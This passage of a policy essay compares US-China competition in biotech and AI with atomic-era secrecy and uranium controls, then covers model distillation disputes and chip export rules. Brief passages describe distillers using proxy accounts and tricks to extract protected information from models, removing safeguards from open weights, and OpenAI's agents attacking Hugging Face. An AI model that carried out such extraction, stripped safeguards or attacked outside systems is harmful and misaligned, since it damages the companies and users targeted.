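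In October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules that would require Americans to report some investments in Chinese biotechnology and forbid others. *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the proposal covers share purchases, some loans and joint ventures, but does not mention licensing, one of the most common deals between big drug companies and Chinese ones. The Treasury admitted that restrictions could themselves damage national security if they led to "significant public health risks". A Senate bill introduced in August would go further and bring licensing under review, according to Stacker's *If Congress starts reviewing licensing deals, diligence gets a documentation problem* (2026).

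A week after the Treasury's proposal, the administration banned imports from BGI and two of its affiliates, accusing them of links to forced labour in Xinjiang, which BGI denies. China's commerce ministry called the ban "political manipulation" (Tang, 2026, *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*). The stated reason was unrelated to a technology race, though lawmakers had worried about BGI for years.

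### China's plans and its position in 2026

China's government has promoted biotechnology for about twenty years. It announced plans for industrial bases in 2007, named biotechnology a "strategic emerging industry" in 2011 and began reforming its slow drug approval system in 2015. The country now has more than 100 biotechnology research parks. In 2014 Xi Jinping told the Chinese Academy of Sciences that China must not become a "technological vassal" of other countries. The American commissioners similarly fear dependence on China.

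The commission goes further and describes China's goal as "global economic and military supremacy". It bases this partly on a policy of sharing civilian research with the armed forces, which are supposed to be "world-class" by 2049. The Chinese military is interested in biology, but the speech by Xi that the commission quotes at greatest length, from April 2020, is about drugs, vaccines and the study of epidemics, which any leader might have spoken about early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

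Assessments of China's current position depend on what one counts. Verst (2026) gave a House committee figures for Phase I trials, in which doctors first test a drug on people. Verst was testifying for IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials. *China now accounts for 20% of global drug development* (GaBI Online, 2026) counts drugs in development, and *Efforts in drug innovation bear fruit as nation sees record approvals* (Li, 2026) counts the companies that do the research.

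| Share of the world total | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I trial starts by country, 2025 (Verst) | 31% | 27% |
| Drugs in development, January 2026 (GaBI Online) | 20% | 40% |
| Companies in drug research, 2026 (Li) | 19% | 41% |

China has led in Phase I trials since 2021, but Verst found that the growth came mainly from Chinese companies testing their own drugs at home. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese companies started fewer trials in 2025 than in 2024, while American companies started more. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, but 30 of them only in China, so many Chinese drugs have yet to succeed abroad.

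Foreign companies clearly want some Chinese drugs. In a licensing deal, a Chinese company sells another company the right to develop and market its drug in other countries. Alice Li (2026) reports in *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny* that such deals were worth a record of about $110 billion in the first half of 2026. TMTPost (2026), a Chinese business news site, counts 81 deals in those six months, whereas the American commission counted 33 in all of 2023. The dollar total overstates the money that has changed hands, because buyers usually pay most of the price only if the drug succeeds.

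### AI and biology together

The commission fears permanent defeat largely because of AI. Its report predicts a "ChatGPT moment for biotechnology" and warns that if China reaches it first, the United States will never catch up. The report's main example of what AI can do is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take months or years, but scientists have used AlphaFold and similar tools to predict hundreds of millions. The next step is to design new proteins, drugs and materials on a computer and make only the most promising.

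The commission points to BioMap, a Chinese company founded by the head of Baidu, which has built a biological model with more than 100 billion parameters. *Can AI collaborations power China's next wave of blockbuster drug deals?* (Zhang, 2026) describes Chinese drug makers turning to AI-designed drugs for their next foreign sales.

A country that leads in biotechnology might keep its lead through data. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that laboratories had filled over decades, mostly one structure at a time. A country with more biological data could train better models, use them to choose better experiments and so collect still more data. The commission therefore wants to link American datasets for researchers and keep sensitive records away from China. It worries about BGI because the company sequences genes for customers around the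 world, which gives it a great deal of data.

A sudden lead is hard to gain in medicine, though, because an AI program can propose a drug in days but doctors still have to give it to patients and wait. The IQVIA Institute found early signs that AI-driven drug programmes succeed more often, but trials took longer overall in 2025 and the gaps between trials grew by three months. A rival would have years to notice a breakthrough and respond. DeepMind also published AlphaFold's predictions for anyone to use, including researchers in China.

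Military uses might not face the same delays, since a government making weapons would not wait for a drug regulator's approval. The commission imagines untraceable new diseases and Chinese soldiers whose enhanced minds work with AI. It concedes that such "super soldiers" may sound like science fiction. They are a weak reason to hurry now. New diseases are a more serious worry, but an American lead in drug design would help against them only if it produced vaccines, treatments and early warning. Funding those directly would make more sense than trying to lead in everything.

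### How far the word "race" fits

In most of biotechnology, coming second is bearable. If a company in Shanghai discovers a better cancer drug, American patients can benefit from it, and an American company may earn most of the profit by licensing it. The Chinese company has to publish the details to get a patent, and other companies may copy the drug once the patent expires. American companies still lose sales and jobs when a competitor is first, which is a reason for industrial policy. But this is ordinary commercial competition, and it gives nobody lasting power over other countries.

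The commission makes a stronger case about supplies. If China makes an ingredient that American hospitals cannot do without, it could withhold it in a crisis, as it withheld gallium and germanium from American chipmakers in late 2024. But this problem is easier to solve than the word "race" suggests, because the United States could protect itself with a second supplier or a stockpile, even if China remained the cheapest producer and the better inventor.

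The old fear could return over biological weapons. The commission says that the United States will never have an offensive programme and that mastering biotechnology is the best deterrent against other countries' programmes. Chinese officials can't check this any better than Soviet officials could in 1972, and American officials have the same problem with China. Research on defence can also look a lot like research on attack, so a race to master biology for defence could persuade each government that the other was preparing to attack.

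Biological capabilities also spread more easily than nuclear ones. A country that wants an atomic bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which can only be made in large, conspicuous factories. Biotechnology relies on published research and on equipment that ordinary laboratories and drug companies use. The commission calls biotechnology supply chains "particularly diffuse" and notes that breakthroughs often come from small companies, so it advises against broad export controls. Secrecy has also worked poorly in the past. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet weapons research after 1972 followed one already visible in the earlier American programme, partly because American officials had been careless about what they published.

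Cheating is also harder to detect with biological weapons than with nuclear ones. American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet atomic test within a week, but firm evidence of the expanded Soviet biological weapons programme took almost eighteen years to emerge. Even so, Leitenberg found virtually no sign that the programme had spread to other countries. Nuclear powers have little need for biological weapons, and most other governments don't seem to want them.

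Small groups may become a greater danger as the tools improve, and being ahead of China would not stop them. An epidemic would harm both China and the United States, whoever started it. The commission recognises this in one of its four principles, which is to work with other countries on safety standards, "including China where prudent".

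## Keeping knowledge from a rival: atomic secrets and AI models

In 1933 Leó Szilárd thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. He feared what Germany might do with the idea, so he patented it and in 1936 gave the patent to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, finds that the patent changed very little, because the chain reaction was easy to think of once news of fission spread in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer and Frédéric Joliot-Curie all thought of it within about a week.

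Szilárd persuaded Fermi to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. On 22 April 1939 it reported in *Nature* that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on the subject.

Szilárd had more success in 1940. In May the physicist Louis Turner sent him a draft paper on how to make a new element, now called plutonium, that could be used in a bomb. Turner agreed to delay publishing it. The Germans worked out the same idea by July, so the delay made little difference to them. Soviet physicists did not learn of the idea until 1943, from spies.

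### The graphite result

Fermi also agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite, and many histories treat this as the secret that hurt Germany most. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, tested German graphite and found it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans settled on heavy water, which was so scarce that they relied on a single plant in Norway. Fermi had measured a much lower absorption nine months earlier, so publishing his result might have shown the Germans that Bothe was wrong.

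*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) corrects the wartime measurements with modern data and argues that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. The table gives absorption in millibarns. A German theorist had calculated that a graphite reactor would not work if absorption was above 7.8 millibarns. Boron matters because even a few parts per million absorb a lot of neutrons.

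| Material | Neutron absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |
| Graphite made for the first American reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary American graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Best German graphite | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Bothe mistakenly blamed the carbon rather than the boron in it. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months, and the German army knew of his finding when it reviewed the project in February 1942. The army rejected graphite because it thought nobody in Germany could make the material any purer. The Americans solved the problem with an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940, and its steelworks were desperately short of coke of any kind.

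The Germans would have learned from Fermi's result that purer graphite could work, but not how to get any. They might also have missed the result, since Ord notes that they don't seem to have noticed a good measurement of graphite that Soviet physicists published in an American journal in 1940. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, introduced Katja Grace's case study of Szilárd's efforts. According to Hatz, Grace found that Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success at best.

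A better example of a useful secret is Frisch and Peierls's calculation of how little uranium a bomb needed. They sent it to the British government instead of a journal, and the German project apparently never considered the kind of bomb Frisch and Peierls described. But secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of well-known scientists disappeared from the journals.

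### The Smyth Report and the McMahon Act

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official account of how it had built the bomb, written by the physicist Henry Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, knew that his scientists would soon go home and talk, so he wanted a clear line between what they could and could not discuss. The account described in outline how to separate uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. It left out implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the account as a delicate balance between openness and secrecy.

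The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that the Hanford reactors had suffered from "poisoning", in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. According to Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, officials removed the passage before Princeton University Press published a new edition in September 1945. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the missing passage that the problem was important.

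In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the atomic bomb with other countries, but 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. Support for strict secrecy grew in February 1946, when the press reported that Soviet spies had been at work in Canada and the United States. Congress passed the McMahon Act that year, ending atomic cooperation with every other country from 1 January 1947, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to design the bomb. Roosevelt had promised Churchill that the partnership would continue, but the promise was secret and American officials had mislaid their copy. UK Defence Journal recounts that Senator McMahon later apologised to Churchill and said the law would never have passed if Congress had known about the promise.

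Britain started its own programme in January 1947, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. The law kept American documents from the British, but their scientists still knew what they had learned at Los Alamos. It probably delayed the British bomb and made it more expensive. It came too late to keep the design from the Soviet Union, whose spies had already taken it. The Soviet Union tested its bomb three years before Britain did.

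### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who joined the British project in 1941 and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. Theodore Hall was a young American physicist there. Each gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the implosion bomb without knowing about the other. Beria suspected a trick, but two separate accounts that agreed were harder to dismiss. Neither man spied for money. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to "the good of the world" worked better than payment, and the Soviet Union was then an American ally.

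In 1944 Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, noted that his latest batch of material from spies came to about 3,000 pages. But he could not tell his colleagues where it came from. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) quotes Holloway's account that Kurchatov dropped hints in seminars and proposed promising lines of research, which the other physicists had to work through for themselves.

Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union range from six months to two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites that whole range for Fuchs alone. For Soviet spying as a whole, Ord gives one to two years, and the Federation of American Scientists reports estimates of about two years. The historian Richard Rhodes also says two years, mainly because the Soviets heard about plutonium in March 1943 rather than August 1945. That seems generous, since the Soviet project stayed tiny until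 Hiroshima and was short of uranium afterwards. When former intelligence officers took credit for the bomb in the 1990s, the Soviet scientists published the secret record to show how much they had still had to solve, though they agreed that the spies had saved them from false trails.

Fuchs also influenced the Americans. He had attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, and he signed a confession in London four days before Truman decided to pursue the weapon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the confession affected that decision but says it definitely influenced Truman's next directive. Discovering a leak can therefore speed up a race as much as the leak itself, because the leader starts to believe its rival is closer.

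The most valuable atomic secret was that a bomb would work, and the United States revealed it at Hiroshima. Before then, Ord explains, a government risked spending a fortune and getting nothing, because nobody knew whether building a bomb would take years or decades. Afterwards, a government knew it could build one if it spent enough.

AI companies reveal that a method works whenever they release a model that uses it successfully. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which reasons at length before it answers. The company hid the full reasoning, partly to stop competitors from copying it, but the test scores showed that the method worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on many tests. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, but after o1 it knew the approach could work.

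### How AI knowledge travels

A follower can learn a great deal from published research. Google published the transformer, and Chinese companies have published much of their own work since. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) credits DeepSeek with popularising a design called mixture of experts in large open models. Such a model uses only the relevant part of itself for each piece of text, which saves computing power. The leading American models now use this design too. A research paper gives a follower the idea and evidence that it works, but usually leaves out the training data and many of the small choices that make a large training run succeed. American companies now guard these details as trade secrets.

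Employees who change companies take with them some of the knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and are not worth spending money on again. All eight people who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, several of them to found competitors, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. New employees cannot legally bring chips or data with them, and what they know goes out of date within a year or two. Some also take documents. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computers while secretly working with Chinese companies.

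Stealing a model's weights would give a rival far more than Fuchs's papers gave the Soviet Union, which still had to build reactors and factories. A thief who copies the weights has a finished product. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte and fits on a cheap portable drive. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them online within about a week. The thief would still need a lot of chips to run a large model for many users, and would not learn from the weights how to train the next one. Theft could wipe out a lead immediately, but the leader would regain it with its next model unless the thief stole that one too.

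Distillation lets a developer copy abilities from another company's model without breaking into its systems. The developer sends the model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This replaces a good deal of expensive work, such as paying experts to write examples, but the developer still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. It can also learn only what the other model's answers reveal, so distillation alone can help it catch up but not get ahead.

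### The distillation dispute of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Also in early 2026, Anthropic claimed, according to The Next Web, that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had created 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many ordinary customers would exceed.

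On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took up the complaint in a memorandum to federal agencies. Asia Times quotes him describing campaigns "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" and says they used tricks to make American models reveal protected information. PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) quotes him as saying that the foreigners responsible were "principally based in China". He promised to share information with American companies, to help them detect distillation and to look for ways to punish it.

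The memorandum contained no penalties. The day before, a House committee had approved a bill to list the companies responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the Washington think tank IAPS, argued that the White House should also have dealt with the distillers' access to advanced chips.

Kratsios went further in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He accused the company of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable and of using restricted Nvidia chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), senior fellow Chris McGuire cites two publicly visible signs of such training: K3's responses often identify it as Claude, and its writing resembles Fable's.

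Neither sign proves much by itself, because the internet is full of text written by chatbots, and a model can pick up another's name and habits without anyone intending it. DeepSeek gave roughly this explanation for R1 in 2025, when referees for *Nature* raised the question. Its researchers denied having copied OpenAI's reasoning examples but acknowledged that their web training data probably contained text by other companies' models. This is a reasonable explanation for why a model sounds like Claude, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's account records, which are much stronger evidence if they are accurate, though outsiders cannot inspect them.

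The Decoder finds some support for the accusation in K3's poor hacking results. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so training on Claude's answers would provide few examples of them. This fits the results, but K3 was also months behind in mathematics, which Anthropic does not block. Moonshot may just have concentrated on programming and agentic work. Fable was also less than two months old when K3 came out, so it could have contributed only to the last stage of training. Moonshot most likely distilled American models to some extent but had to build most of K3 itself.

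McGuire doubts that the United States can stop distillation completely. Any company that sells answers to the public also sells them to people working for its competitors. The company can close suspicious accounts, hide the model's reasoning or keep its best model for selected partners, but each of these measures also hurts its business with honest customers.

### Why companies give models away

When a company releases a model's weights, rivals don't need to steal them. The Chinese companies that do this have several reasons. Luong writes that wide use leads other developers to improve the models, which attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Sharing methods also helps companies that are short of chips, and Beijing supports open models partly to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Chinese customers are reluctant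 to pay for software anyway. Luong leaves open whether China would still favor open models if it had enough chips.

A follower also has less to lose from revealing what it knows. Ord suggests this is why the Soviet bomb project was rather careless about secrecy. When the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his way to the Moscow laboratory, a child told him it was over the fence, "where they're making the atomic bomb". Moonshot can likewise publish K3 without giving the leading American companies much they don't already have. If a Chinese company took a clear lead, it would have a strong reason to stop publishing.

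Many American companies defend open weights. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Google and twenty others signed an open letter against "premature restrictions", arguing that these would drive innovation abroad and let China dominate the field. Some signatories have an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. But open models are also useful for defence, and Hugging Face used them that month to help fight off an attack by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic did not sign the letter, though Amodei said it had never called for a ban.

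The main argument against open weights is that anyone who has them can remove the safeguards and misuse the model, and nobody can take the weights back. This is a good reason to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, but a weaker reason for the United States to ban Chinese models at home, because criminals and foreign governments could still download them.

### How long a lead can last

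Judging from the atomic spies, Ord expects an AI company's key ideas to reach rivals within about two months to two years, even if the company were as well guarded as Los Alamos. A company that left safety work until just before it finished building powerful AI would have almost no time for it, because rivals would be close behind. He concludes that safety research has to go on alongside the rest of the work.

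Ord's range comes from one very successful spy network, which he admits may have been unusual. The Soviet Union could recruit from communist groups in Western universities, and no other country did nearly as well. Secrecy worked better against Germany, which seems to have had no good spies in the project. But AI companies are easier targets than Los Alamos. They hire from all over the world, sell access to their models and let their employees leave. The American lead of roughly four to eight months in released models also falls within his range.

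More secrecy might extend the lead, but it could also cause the government to misjudge how long the lead will last. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how Groves used his control of information to win arguments. The secrecy rules kept Bush and Conant from arguing for their more accurate forecast of the Soviet bomb, and Truman accepted Groves's view that the monopoly would last. The American negotiators of 1946 accepted it too. They expected to stay ahead for decades, so they saw little need to compromise with Moscow over the Baruch Plan.

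Secrecy confused the armed forces too. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 atomic bombs. The United States had about seven at the end of that year, but the planners were not allowed to know how many there were. None of the bases they meant to use could load an atomic bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe accept that secrecy is sometimes useful, for example when leaders want to approach an enemy without angering voters at home. But they think it usually strengthens the people who are most afraid of the rival, because nobody else has the information to contradict them.

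The two lessons conflict less than they seem to. Ord's argument supports protecting weights and training methods, since even a few extra months could be useful, while Zaidi and Dafoe's supports being open with decision-makers about what the models can do and how far ahead they are. A company can secure the weights and still let outside evaluators test the model. A government that classified the whole subject would probably gain a little time and then overestimate how much time it had.

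On either view, a lead that rests only on knowledge is likely to last months, or perhaps a year or two. The bomb spread more slowly because knowing how to build one was not enough. The Soviet Union had the plutonium design in 1945 but needed four more years to produce the plutonium and test a bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that the knowledge soon spread, yet very few countries have acquired the weapon. Oppenheimer understood this early. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he believed that international control had to rest on something other than secrecy, and he proposed controlling uranium.

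## Keeping materials from a rival: uranium and AI chips

A country that wants a nuclear bomb has to make highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily, but weapons usually use uranium that is about 90 percent uranium-235. The forms behave alike chemically, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight, for example by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and workers must extract it by remote control from intensely radioactive fuel. Both routes take years, need special equipment and are hard to hide. Reactors give off heat that satellites can detect, and extraction plants release gases that drift across borders.

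### The attempt to corner uranium

General Groves tried to keep the Soviet Union from getting uranium ore. The staff of his secret Murray Hill Area Project read tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, to locate the world's uranium. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), the Manhattan Project hid the spending from Congress by moving tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account. In 1945 Belgium granted the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union.

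That December, Groves (1945) reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of the uranium then being produced. This figure excluded deposits that nobody had started to mine. He estimated that the Trust's countries had only 35 percent of the poor deposits that might be developed in ten years or more if cost were ignored, and that Russia and Argentina had the other 65 percent. He thought Russia could probably not use its ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", and within two months Stalin had told Kurchatov to spare no expense.

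Soviet geologists found promising ore in Kazakhstan and Tajikistan, but it was so remote that building the mines and roads would take years. East Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied most of the early ore, and by 1948 the Soviet Union had enough for industrial production. Groves's plan had relied on a mistake about geology. Physics Today's *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco* explains that geologists of the time believed uranium was rare and lay mainly in a few rich deposits in the Congo, Canada and Czechoslovakia. Even if they had been right, Stalin could still have obtained ore from Czechoslovakia. The shortage slowed the Soviet project at first, but the Trust could not establish a monopoly.

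### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

Later controls concentrated on enriched uranium and plutonium, which are much scarcer than ore. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and they worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. These five promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The other members promise not to acquire the weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003.

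Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that no nuclear material goes missing. Each country declares its material, and the inspectors weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which the agency sets at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. They aim to detect the loss of that much highly enriched uranium within a month. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

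Inspectors are less good at finding what a country has not declared. Iraq did some of its secret weapons work next to buildings that inspectors regularly visited, and they learned of it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then wrote a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, but it is voluntary. Inspectors also need a government's permission to enter. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a dispute over Iran also prevented agreement at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference, the third in a row to fail.

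Governments restricted sales of equipment too. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied on little more than a promise of peaceful use. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on guidelines for sensitive exports. The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan got around these guidelines for years with a private network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

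### Why only nine countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the bomb (*The President's News Conference*, American Presidency Project, 1963). Asterisk traces the forecast to a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who named eight countries that might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. China and Israel did have them by then. India and South Africa built them later, as did Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on his list. South Africa has since dismantled its bombs, leaving nine nuclear powers today.

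Defenders of the treaty and its controls argue that how fast the bomb spreads matters as much as how many countries get it, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Only three countries have built their first bomb since India's test in 1974. Controls have done much less to limit the arsenals of countries that already had the bomb. The United States and Russia still have almost 86 percent of all warheads, and all nine nuclear-armed countries strengthened their arsenals in 2025, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026).

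It is hard to say how much of the restraint is due to the treaty. Sceptics argue that most members never wanted a bomb, so they gave up nothing by promising not to build one. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that so few countries have sought the bomb that reclassifying a handful of events can change a study's result, and nobody can compare history with a world that had no treaty. CSIS's companion article, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, still concludes that the treaty has probably had some effect.

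Alliances explain much of why more countries did not build nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had reason to fear China after its first nuclear test in 1964, but the United States protected them. Sweden had no such ally and could have built a bomb, but it decided in the 1960s that it would be safer without one. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. Many governments have resisted since, and Asterisk gives them most of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

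Controls seem to have worked best on countries that had another way to feel safe. In the 1970s both South Korea and Pakistan arranged to buy plants from France for extracting plutonium, and the United States pushed to have both sales cancelled. South Korea gave way in 1976 because it could not risk losing American protection. Losing the French plant delayed Pakistan, which had lost a war to India in 1971, but it kept pursuing a bomb by turning to centrifuges, using designs that Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

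The treaty was also a joint effort by the two superpowers to restrain other countries. The United States had earlier tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union by buying it up through Groves's Trust, but this failed within four years. American controls on AI chips are aimed at the main rival, so in this respect they resemble the Trust more than the treaty.

### Who makes advanced chips

Very few companies can make the best AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell one of these machines to China.

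ASML's monopoly may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype lithography machine that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government aimed to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rules covered chips and the tools for making them. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how the United States then worked with the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment, to restrict exports of the tools. Without their help, China could have bought similar machines elsewhere.

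Nvidia kept designing chips just within the limits. The 2022 rules applied to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, which matched the H100 at arithmetic but exchanged data more slowly. American officials closed this loophole in October 2023, and Nvidia produced the H20. It had about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its fast memory still made it good at running already trained models. A further update added 140 companies and other organisations to a trade blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

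The Trump administration changed course several times. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip in China, which was in effect a ban, and Nvidia lost $4.5 billion. In July it agreed to let sales resume, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. But Chinese officials said they suspected the chip had hidden "back doors" and discouraged companies from buying it.

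In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which is more than six times as fast at arithmetic as the H20, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department opened the way for licences, while the House of Representatives passed a bill to let officials restrict access to American chips over the internet, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that these moves sent mixed signals about Washington's aims. A government that wants China to have less computing power has no obvious reason to let it buy better chips. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that bargaining over export controls in trade deals puts the controls' credibility at risk.

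### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies can also get American chips without a licence, through smugglers. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Its workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that did not exist.

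Renting is simpler, because a developer in Beijing can use chips in Malaysia or Thailand over the internet without moving them. For nearly twenty years American officials had held that selling computing power this way was not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The White House says the banned chips on which Moonshot trained Kimi K3 were in Thailand. It is unclear whether this was illegal, because renting the chips to Moonshot may not have broken any rule if a Thai company had imported them lawfully.

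The administration restricted the renting of advanced chips in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. Under the rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence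 whoever their customers are, because officials think chips sold there may end up in China. The rule also formally scrapped most of the Biden administration's January 2025 plan for licensing chips worldwide, which Trump's officials had never enforced.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to

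12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which are as fast as H200s at arithmetic. That cluster would be far over the limit, but a company that rented 760 H200s could do the same training in about five months. The limit would be a much bigger obstacle to training a 2026 frontier model. Officials count data centres that are linked to work as one together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting its work between them. It might still evade the limit by using a company registered elsewhere, since the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows.

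### Huawei and China's own export controls

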